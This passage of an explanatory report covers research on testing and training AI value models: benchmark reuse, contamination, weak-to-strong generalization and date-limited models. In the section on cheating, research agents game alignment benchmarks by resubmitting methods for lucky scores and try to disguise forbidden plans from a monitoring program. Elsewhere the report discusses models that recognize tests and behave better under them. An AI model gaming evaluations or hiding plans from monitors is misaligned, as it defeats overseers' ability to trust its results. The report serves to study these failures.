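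Later reinforcement learning could also have outweighed the documents' effect. In OpenAI's experiment, it changed scores on the realistic tests more than the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their training scenarios rewarded harmless behavior, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Li and colleagues saw a hint that further training can reduce the documents' benefit. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, although by then both versions were so close to zero misconduct that the test could hardly distinguish them.

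The documents also differ in content and timing. Anthropic's discuss the principles and character of a specific assistant at length, whereas OpenAI's describe AIs in various fictional situations. OpenAI's researchers wonder whether documents would work better earlier in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which adds documents about compassion after pretraining, suggests that late documents may be more prominent because the model learned them last, but that mixing them in throughout might have a larger effect.

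Differences in later training are the best-supported explanation, but none of these studies varied one factor at a time in the same model. Researchers could settle much of the question by training copies of one model on either Anthropic's or OpenAI's documents, each with and without demonstrations, and then giving every copy the same reinforcement learning.

A model can also learn about a character without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap too, so a tester who asks only one of those questions could misjudge the model's values. More reassuringly, models that answered open-ended questions about the constitution well tended to blackmail less.

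### Better arguments without better judgment

Rewarding good reasoning does not always improve judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that, in each one, no action could satisfy both duties. The model argued every dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, including utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments each time, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best.

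The researchers then tested the model on three benchmarks not used in training. On ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, swapping the order of the two options changed the original model's verdict in 14.3 percent of cases and the trained model's in 6.6 percent. The trained model also gave much more direct advice on posts about everyday problems in ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy.

But its judgments didn't become more independent or more accurate. ELEPHANT includes conflicts told from both sides, and the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3). It accepted a user's questionable framing slightly more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2). On MORABLES, which asks for the moral of a fable, accuracy fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

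De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may rely on whatever premises the user supplies. After training, the model used "must" and "should" more often and made fewer concessions, which fits this explanation. Two variants, one trained on invented dilemmas and the other also rewarded for its hidden reasoning, gave equally stable verdicts but sided with the narrator more often. The stability did not carry over to judging which of two human-written arguments was better, where reversing their order changed the trained model's choice 38.5 percent of the time, up from 29.9 percent before training.

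The experiment used one small model that graded its own arguments, and the researchers trained each version only once. Larger models with independent graders might do better. Anthropic's results do not conflict with these, because Anthropic rewrote its training responses to fit a particular set of principles, while the Google researchers rewarded arguments for their quality, regardless of their conclusions. A tester who measured only the effect of reordering would have reported a clear success. To treat steady conduct as a sign of good values, testers would also need to change the user's framing and check that the model notices false premises.

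### Acting against a verdict

A model can also have the opposite problem, reaching a sound verdict and then not acting on it. In the study with Dana and the falsified hospital waiting times, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of this contradiction comes from pressure and how much from the test itself. Each of the 248 main scenarios has a matching version without the pressure. In Dana's, for example, her bonus and job are not at risk.

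The analysis focuses on scenarios where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a stable verdict and broke the rule at least 15 percent of the time. In 19 percent of these, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. It did the same in 10 percent of the twins, perhaps because it could reason before giving a verdict but not before acting. Among scenarios with usable results in both versions, the pressure added about 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 19. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, showed a smaller but clearer effect of 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6).

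A model may therefore sometimes contradict its judgment in a conduct test because that judgment was never firm, rather than because it gave up its values under pressure. In 74 of the 208 scenarios in the main groups, OLMo-3's judgment changed from one attempt to the next.

The gap also depended on how developers had trained the model after pretraining. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each built an assistant from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model. Meta's assistant acted against its own verdicts more often under pressure, but the study detected no such effect in Ai2's Tulu 3. This is only one pair of assistants, but it shows that pretraining alone does not determine whether a model will act on its judgment. Testers can investigate why an assistant misbehaved by asking it for a verdict on the same scenario. If the verdict is also wrong, the model may have the wrong values or may have misunderstood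 the situation. If the verdict is right, more training on verdicts might not help.

The models committed fewer such violations when they first thought about the stakes, but doing so did not always favor the people affected. Reblitz-Richardson also tried scenarios in which obeying a written rule, such as waiting for approval, would harm someone who was not present. Thinking first still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B toward obeying the rule. The effect was much weaker in Meta's model, which tended to contact the person who could give approval.

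In Anthropic's blackmail test, respecting rules and protecting people both require the assistant not to blackmail Kyle. A model could pass by following either value, and only scenarios in which the two conflict can show which one it follows.

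## Evidence on test suites that are used again and again

Developers rarely run a test just once. Anthropic's researchers, for example, used the same misconduct tests to compare many training datasets. When earlier scores influence what developers try next, later versions of the model depend on the test, and the error margin for a single held-out score no longer applies. This practice, called adaptive reuse, can inflate scores even if no test scenario enters the training data.

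### How scores reveal the test

For one version of a value model and 2,000 independent scenarios, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 3.0 points. Now suppose the developers fix 200 versions before they see any score. The probability that at least one of the 200 scores is badly off is at most 200 times the probability for a single version. The margin that holds for all of them at once, with 95 percent confidence, is therefore

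$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \cdot 200 / 0.05)}{2 \cdot 2000}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. The number of versions only appears inside a logarithm, so 20,000 fixed versions would raise the margin to just 5.8 points.

This reasoning fails once a version depends on earlier scores. In an extreme case, 200 versions guess at random on every pair of options. Their true accuracy is 50 percent, but by luck each scores a little above or below that. The developer reverses all the answers of those that scored below 50, so that every version scores above 50, by 0.9 points on average. Version 201 then answers each pair by majority vote among the other 200. Each of them is right slightly more often than chance on these particular scenarios, and the vote combines these small advantages. Version 201 therefore gets about 60 percent of the test right, but still only 50 percent of new scenarios. Picking the best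 of the 200 guessers would have given a test score of about 53 percent.

The inflation from such procedures grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of versions and *n* the number of scenarios. With 200 versions and 2,000 scenarios, this is about 0.32, so the worst-case bias is on the order of 32 points. The simple vote produces about a third of that. To keep the bias constant, the number of scenarios would have to grow as fast as the number of versions. A developer can do a milder version of this unintentionally, by keeping every small change that happens to raise the score.

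### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes one way to make a test set last longer by controlling what developers learn from it. A program stands between the developer and the held-out data, and compares each submitted model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model has probably overfitted the training data, and the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and the noise hides the influence of any single scenario. Each time the program returns a noisy held-out score, it uses up part of a budget, and when the budget is gone the developers need new data.

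With well-designed noise added to the scores, the number of scenarios needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of versions. This is much slower than the growth with exact scores, but faster than the logarithmic growth for versions fixed in advance.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, restored the logarithmic dependence on the number of submissions by reporting only the best result so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their program announces a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin. If the best score is 81 and the margin is one point, versions that score 80.2 and 81.6 both get the answer "81", and a version that scores 82.3 gets "82". The vote among random guessers would fail because almost all of them would get the same answer. However, a developer whose model falls short doesn't find out by how much.

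### Less overfitting than the worst case

Two studies from 2019 checked how years of reuse had affected popular benchmarks. One of them, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, built new test sets for two collections of labeled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, as summarized in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test mostly carried over to the new one. If researchers had been fitting the quirks of the old test, the later improvements should have disappeared on the new one. Accuracy more likely fell because the new photographs were somewhat harder.

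Roelofs and colleagues looked at more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard during the competition, but a separate test decides the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

One explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, which is roughly how the Ladder would make them behave. Another is that models for the same task make similar mistakes, so testing 200 versions gives far fewer than 200 independent chances of a lucky score. Both studies concern tasks with fairly settled answers, and both were done before automated research let agents test hundreds of versions in a few days.

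Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of one common form of reuse, choosing a model's settings by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models on two image-style tasks and three language tasks. In each run, they drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised scores by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small paraphrase task. Scores did not rise in almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. The ranking of the eight model designs did not change on CIFAR-10, and only two adjacent designs swapped places on the paraphrase task.

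This is reassuring for people who use leaderboards to rank models, but less so for anyone who needs to know a value model's actual error rate, since a ranking can be right even when every score is too high. The search was also random. None of the 30 combinations was chosen using an earlier score, so the experiment is more like the 200 fixed versions than the majority vote. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a method that learns from earlier results could overfit more, and that their experiment does not show what happens when a whole research community shares a test.

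### What research agents learn from a validation set

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied searches that do respond to scores. A model can overfit a test only if information about that test reaches it, so they measured how much information a successful search needs. Agents running Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, including training a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each agent tried up to several hundred versions and saw each one's exact validation score.

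A second agent then condensed the winning recipe into a note of at most 32 tokens, which is enough to name a network size, an optimizer and a few other choices. A third agent trained a new model using only this note and the training data. For 38 of the 41 recipes, the new model beat the original or came within 5 percent of it. With an empty note, the third agent only matched the first agent's first attempt.

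A few words about optimizers can hardly describe the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so the winning recipes probably owed little of their success to those quirks. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because it must cover every possible string of 32 tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a test of 2,000 scenarios, it gives a margin of about 31 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose, since most of those strings would never be a recipe.

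They also checked that the method can detect overfitting. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on separate data. A fresh agent with a 128-token note failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. It also failed on 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce is a useful warning of overfitting but not proof.

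In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each version had beaten the best one so far. They did at least as well on all eight tasks as agents that saw exact scores. This one-bit version of the Ladder has a better guarantee, because the test can influence the search only through a sequence of yes and no answers, and we can count the possible sequences. If developers test up to 200 versions and stop after the seventh improvement, there are about 80 billion possible sequences up to that point. For a test of 2,000 scenarios, that gives a margin of 8.8 points for the last improvement, however the developers use the answers.

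### Tests for agents that improve themselves

A self-improving agent proposes changes to a system, tests them, and keeps those that score better. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined how many of the kept changes are real improvements. Their agent worked on a program that predicts forest type from map data. It proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds and tested them on the same 2,000 examples every time. To check whether each accepted change had helped, the researchers tested it on another 50,000 examples that the agent never used.

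The simplest rule, which accepts the change with the highest score, accepted 13 changes per run. About 19 percent of them did not help or made the program worse, compared with 20.7 percent under the worst rule. Even so, these changes did little harm to the final result. The real improvement under the simplest rule was 7 points, and the reused test overstated the final improvement by less than half a point under every rule.

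Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. It also demands more evidence as the number of possible histories grows. At round *t*, after *p* accepted changes and with *K* proposals per round, the allowed probability of error for one comparison is

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

where α is the error allowed for the whole run. The binomial coefficient counts the ways in which the *p* acceptances could have been spread over the earlier rounds, and the powers of *K* count which proposal won each time. With α at 0.05 and eight proposals, the first comparison may be wrong one time in 640. By round 100, after three acceptances, the limit is about 4 in 10 million billion. To meet it, a change that never did worse than the current program on any example would have to do better on at least 52.

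Over 30 runs, REUSE accepted no false improvements, and the program improved by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for the simplest rule. Dividing the allowed error equally among all possible comparisons also prevented false improvements, but the program then improved by only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it is less strict in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. The experiment used one classification task with definite answers. Human judges disagree about values, which would add noise and make real improvements harder to detect.

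### Why suites with many criteria are more exposed

The Ladder depends on a single definition of the best model. But suites for value models often report honesty, fairness, privacy and other criteria separately, and users weight them differently. The following error rates come from an example in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), with names added for the two criteria.

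| Version | Honesty errors | Fairness errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A leaderboard that ranks by the average would publish results for the first two versions but not the third. But for a user who cares only about fairness, version 3 is a new record, so the suite has to release its result. Each release gives developers more information about the test scenarios.

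With one score and a rule that each new record must beat the old one by 5 points, at most 21 successive versions can set a record. With ten criteria ranked separately, the limit is 201. If users can combine the criteria with any weights they like, the limit grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi prove that the required test size follows the same pattern, growing with the logarithm of the number of versions when the number of criteria is fixed. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of that logarithm, the Ladder loses its advantage and the test has to grow with the square root of the number of versions. For 200 versions the logarithm is only 5.3, although the theorem doesn't include a value for the multiple. Announcing only the approximate winner, without scores, does not avoid the problem.

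They then attacked four real language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. They took two existing models and created thousands of "routers", which send each question to one model or the other at random. One attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. Another received the per-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. Each attacker combined the promising routers into a final router by vote.

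With scores by task, the final router ranked first on the reused questions in 95 percent of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. With overall records only, it did so in 49 percent. On HELM Lite, the rates were 99.2 and 0.8 percent. No final router ranked first on fresh questions. The trials were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, their results mean that the reassuring record of single-score leaderboards may not carry over to a suite that reports ten values.

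Scores for individual criteria are less precise because each is based on fewer scenarios. If a suite divides 2,000 scenarios evenly among ten criteria, each criterion has only 200. Testing 200 versions fixed in advance then produces 2,000 scores, ten for each version. The margin that covers all of these scores at once is about 17 points, compared with 4.7 for the overall score. Reporting only the overall score would avoid the wider margin, but it would not show that a model had become more honest and less fair.

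### Agents that optimize alignment benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether this kind of optimization really improves behavior. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, privacy violations and social bias. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would reduce it in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. The agents could read one another's results, and together they produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure.

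Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimize. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

*s*_b is the trained model's score and *s*_b⁰ is the original model's score, with 1 as the maximum. If honesty on one benchmark rises from 0.60 to 0.84, *c*_b is 0.6. The overall score is the geometric mean of the *c*_b fractions. Fractions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.49, but 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give zero, so a method has to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents saw the separate fractions, but a single fixed rule determined which method was best, which avoids the many competing rankings that Allouah and Duchi warn about.

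The agents never saw test examples, and they didn't know that each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which tested the same underlying fault in different material. For deception, the agents optimized for three parts of a benchmark called MASK, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing, the hidden benchmark also changed the format, from text tasks to an agent using tools. For power seeking and privacy, two of the ten cases, the hidden benchmark was a withheld part of a benchmark the agents had optimized for, which is a milder test.

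For all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the optimized benchmarks also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods still worked when applied to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also ran audits with Petri. In this tool, one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the tested model, and a judge model rates the worst behavior in the conversation. In these audits, the trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

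When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A method can raise a single score by teaching the model to handle that benchmark's format, but this is less likely to work on several benchmarks with different sources and formats. Even optimizing several did not always produce an improvement that generalized. In an extra run on sycophancy, the agents could only try methods that a judge model rated as unusual. The winning method scored higher on the optimized benchmarks than the method from the ordinary run, but it did worse in the Petri audits and was barely better than the untrained model.

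Behavior that no benchmark rewarded could also get worse. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with a few hundred questions per test, they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points in instruction-following. Scores on the instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### When a hidden benchmark becomes a validation set

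Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the three leading methods for each failure to take forward to the audits and the larger models. They picked the one with the highest hidden score. As they point out, this makes the benchmark a validation set for that choice, so the selected method's score on it is no longer an unbiased estimate.

Suppose three methods all have a true accuracy of 60 percent on a hidden benchmark of 200 questions. Each measured score varies by about 3.5 points through chance, and the highest of the three will on average be about 3 points too high. This bias is small if the researchers choose only once. If they used the hidden benchmark every day to decide what to try next, it would gradually become another benchmark that the methods are optimized for. Keeping it secret from the agents would not help, because the researchers' decisions would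 still carry information from it into the methods.

The result for all ten failures doesn't have this bias, because it concerns the methods that ranked first on the optimized benchmarks, regardless of their hidden scores. The audits were also an independent check, because nobody used them to select anything in the main experiment.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri itself as the target, so the audits were no longer a held-out test. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Because Petri guided the search, 65 percent is a validation score. An unbiased estimate would require an evaluation that was not used in the search.

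### Cheating by the agents

Some agents tried to get higher scores without better methods. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4 percent), and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted essentially the same method in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their proposals. Some trajectories fell into more than one category.

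Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4 percent covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself. Resubmission requires no access to secret data, so isolating the test set cannot prevent it. Limiting submissions, or counting repeated runs only as an average, would remove most of the incentive to resubmit.

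### Contamination

A test can also fail the first time anyone uses it, if its scenarios or close copies of them were in the training data. If a model has memorized the answers to 20 percent of the scenarios and gets 70 percent of the others right, it will score 76 percent overall. Limits on feedback don't help with this, because the model didn't get the information from the scores. Bertran and colleagues name this as a gap in their own argument, since an agent that had memorized validation data in pretraining would not need its 32-token note to pass that information on.

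Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, found that the training data of two reward models, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, overlapped substantially with the original RewardBench. Their own model's training data had very little overlap with it. Their model beat JudgeLRM by 3.2 points on RewardBench and by 7.1 on another benchmark, PandaLM, as one would expect if the overlap had helped JudgeLRM. But the pattern was reversed for RM-R1, which their model beat by 9.3 points on RewardBench and 6.7 on PandaLM. The overlap is a good reason not to treat JudgeLRM's and RM-R1's RewardBench scores as results on unseen cases, but the comparison does not show how much it raised them.

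RewardBench 2 takes most of its prompts from unreleased user queries, which makes copying less likely as long as the queries stay out of later training data. Once developers can download a benchmark, anyone who collects web text or generates training examples with a language model may unknowingly include parts of it.

### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave well because a situation looks like a test. This can happen even when the scenario is completely new, so new scenarios alone do not solve the problem.

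Repeated optimization could make models more likely to recognize tests, even if nobody intends it. A model might act well in 95 percent of the scenarios it recognizes as tests and in 70 percent of the others. If it recognizes one test scenario in five, it scores 75 percent. A version that recognizes four in five scores 90 percent, although it behaves the same in situations it doesn't recognize as tests. A search that keeps the highest-scoring version would choose the second one.

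For this reason, Chen and colleagues added a check when they moved to larger models and used Petri as the target. They rejected any method that made the model show more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated or refuse more harmless requests. The check would miss a model that recognizes tests but gives no sign of it. Chen and colleagues recommend research on evaluations that are hard to tell from real use.

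OpenAI's trait-trained model improved less on prompts from real user traffic, but this is only indirect evidence that it recognizes tests. A cleaner comparison would put the same moral choice into an obvious test and a realistic task, and check whether the model's decision changes.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Overfitting through reuse | Contamination | Test recognition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
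| Fresh scenarios | Removed until developers start to reuse them | Prevents direct copies | Reduced only if they resemble real use | New human judgments |
| Limited feedback | Slowed, with a provable limit in some designs | No effect | No effect | Developers learn less about failures |
| A final test used once | Avoided | Avoided only if the scenarios stay private | Reduced only if they resemble real use | The next version needs another test |

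Fresh scenarios are the most direct remedy, but they take a lot of work when people have to judge every one. Testing 200 versions on 2,000 new scenarios each would require people to judge 400,000 cases. A new set may also be harder or easier than the old one, as happened with ImageNet. If a model scores 88 percent on the old scenarios and 80 percent on the new ones, developers should also run an earlier version on both. If the earlier version also drops by 8 points, the new set is probably just harder. If it drops by much less, the later model probably gained some of its lead by fitting the old set.

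Limited feedback requires the fewest resources, and it hardly slowed progress in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, but those tasks had a single clear measure of success. Someone trying to repair a value model needs to know whether it failed on honesty or fairness, and preferably to read the cases it got wrong. Developers can keep one set of scenarios for that purpose and read it as often as they like, without treating its scores as evidence. They could use a second set, which returns only "better" or "not better", to decide which version to keep.

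The claim about the finished model would then rest on a third set that nobody has used. With 2,000 independent scenarios, the margin for the chosen model is again 3.0 points, no matter how many versions came before it. If the claim is about new domains, the third set should contain only domains that are absent from the other two, and the number of domains matters more than the number of scenarios. Developers also have to decide in advance what they will do if the model fails, because if they revise it and run the final test again, they are reusing the third set.

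## Stand-in experiments with weaker judges and earlier periods

Nobody can write a test scenario about an option that no human could conceive, but experimenters can study a smaller version of the problem. They limit what the judge or test writer can consider, then test the model on cases outside those limits that the experimenters can still check. Researchers have done this, or could do it, in three ways.

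| What has the lower limit | Cases beyond the limit | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A small model that labels the training data | Cases the small model gets wrong | Correct labels that the experimenters hold back |
| A model trained only on text from before a certain date | Later inventions and practices | Later opinion, or the experimenters' own judgment |
| A model whose pretraining data lack a domain | Cases from that domain | Ordinary labels for that domain |

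### A weaker model as the judge

The setup with a weak teacher and a strong student, which Le and colleagues used for preference data, goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers used the teacher as a stand-in for human judges. To show what the student could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. They summarized each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR),

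$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where *A* is accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes cost nothing. The Llama student that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 had a PGR of about 0.32 on that dataset.

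Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, some of them about ethics, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Students did much worse on the preference comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to a value model. They usually recovered about a tenth of the gap there and almost never more than a fifth, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. These are 2023 models, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

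Some remedies helped, but only on some tasks. One added a training term that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions when it disagrees with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. When teacher and student were close in size, it made results slightly worse. Training through a chain of intermediate models helped on chess puzzles, but made little difference on language tasks and none on preferences.

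The researchers could find this out only because they had correct labels. They checked their methods against those labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Someone training a model to make judgments that no human can check would have no such labels, and so no direct way to tell which remedy was working.

Burns and colleagues also point out that their setup may be easier than the real problem. A student can fail by learning to predict its teacher's mistakes. In the preference experiments, the accuracy of students much larger than their teachers often rose at first and then fell before they had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes. But a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to imitate. A language model may be able to predict a human's mistakes easily because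 it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

The other difference is that the students were pretrained on text by people who could do these tasks well, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out something they had already learned. But no existing text contains good judgments about options that no human has conceived.

### When the judge is also on unfamiliar ground

In those experiments, the teacher labeled the same kind of data it had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested a teacher without this advantage. The teacher learned to classify ordinary photographs and then labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

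They then used datasets in which the shift arises from how people collected the images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Images | Weak teacher | Student with teacher's labels | Strong model with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
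| Satellite images, different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

The student recovered about 61 percent of the gap without a shift, but less than 2 percent on average across the three shifted datasets. The shift may not explain the whole difference, since the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty.

Jeon and colleagues' own method, RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted combination of several teachers. It starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weights as the student learns. With three teachers, it recovered 16 percent of the gap on the shifted datasets. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, even without correct labels. The method works if some judges are better than others on the new material but, like averaging reward models, it cannot remove a mistake they all share. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their teachers, which in most experiments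 differed only in random seed, may not be as diverse as human annotators.

The results for preferences were better. The teachers learned from comparisons of helpfulness and then judged comparisons of harmlessness. When GPT-4o judged the final responses, the student had a win rate of 61.4 percent, compared with 59.8 for the teacher and 67.0 for a strong model trained on correct preferences. That is a PGR of about 22 percent, almost the same as when the teacher had learned from harmlessness comparisons (23 percent). But the students in the shifted experiment had three times as many training examples, which could have hidden a loss from the shift. RAVEN raised the PGR to 59 percent.

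### Models of earlier centuries

People in the past lacked concepts that we now have, so a model of their judgments could be tested on options that came later. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took a step toward such a test by further training Llama 3 models on historical texts, one century at a time from the 13th to the 21st. The resulting models stand in for the people of each century. Qiu and colleagues scored the models' values on 19 dimensions, using moral dilemmas and questionnaires.

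In one challenge from Qiu and colleagues, an algorithm receives the preferences of successive centuries and has to produce a model whose values are close to those of later centuries. The simplest algorithms train on the most recent preferences, while others extend the trend into the future. With RLHF, extending the trend raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, it made almost no difference (31.3 with the trend extended, 31.7 without). They describe the results as exploratory.

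These models don't have a real conception limit, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the historical training began. Even the 13th-century model was built from one whose training data probably covered in vitro fertilization (IVF). Qiu and colleagues also report that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

### Models that stop at a date

A stricter approach, which several groups have now taken, is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger English model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from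 before 1931.

Later information is hard to keep out of the training texts. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms. They also avoided modern systems for transcribing scanned pages, because those systems sometimes insert modern facts. Talkie can still produce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

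Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how well such cutoffs hold. They collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated how surprising each model found a description of the event and its year. Surprise is measured in bits per byte,

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}}$$

where the *t*ᵢ are the tokens and the probabilities also take account of a short introductory question. Date-limited models were more surprised by events after their cutoffs, while the surprise of a modern Llama model stayed comparatively flat. This is good evidence that the models lack most later knowledge, but an average over events cannot show that they lack a particular idea. A few leaked pages about "test-tube babies" could spoil a test on IVF. In the experiments by Clymer and colleagues, 6 target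 examples among 650 were often enough to change a fine-tuned model's behavior completely.

Modern values can also enter when developers turn the model into an assistant. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's responses and then trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this makes its behavior less true to its period. For a test of values, this could be a more serious problem than a leaked date, because a modern model's grades may shape the attitudes the test is meant to measure.

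Luo and colleagues took more care at this stage, training their model, TypewriterLM, on responses built from pre-1913 documents. The responses used only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

### Asking a model from 1930 about IVF

To learn how talkie would judge IVF, researchers could describe it in words a reader in 1930 would have understood: a physician takes an egg from a married woman who cannot conceive, fertilizes it in a glass dish with her husband's seed, and returns it to her womb. They would first ask who the child's parents are and where the child grows, to check that the model had followed the description. Then they would ask, in several phrasings, whether the couple acts rightly, or whether IVF is better than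 adopting a child.

It isn't clear that current models would pass the comprehension check. When Levine and colleagues showed pre-1931 models examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, the models could write some correct programs, but only single-line ones or small changes to the examples. On easy science questions, Luo and colleagues measured accuracy of 43 percent for TypewriterLM, 56 percent for talkie, and 77 percent for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. A model's strange verdict on IVF might therefore reflect limited ability rather than the values of 1930.

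Levine and colleagues have built a useful control, a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation but trained on recent web text. If the twin also gave confused answers, the researchers could not attribute the confusion to the cutoff. They should also ask both models about options that were familiar in 1930, such as adoption. If a model misjudges those by the standards of its own time, its answers are a poor basis for conclusions about IVF.

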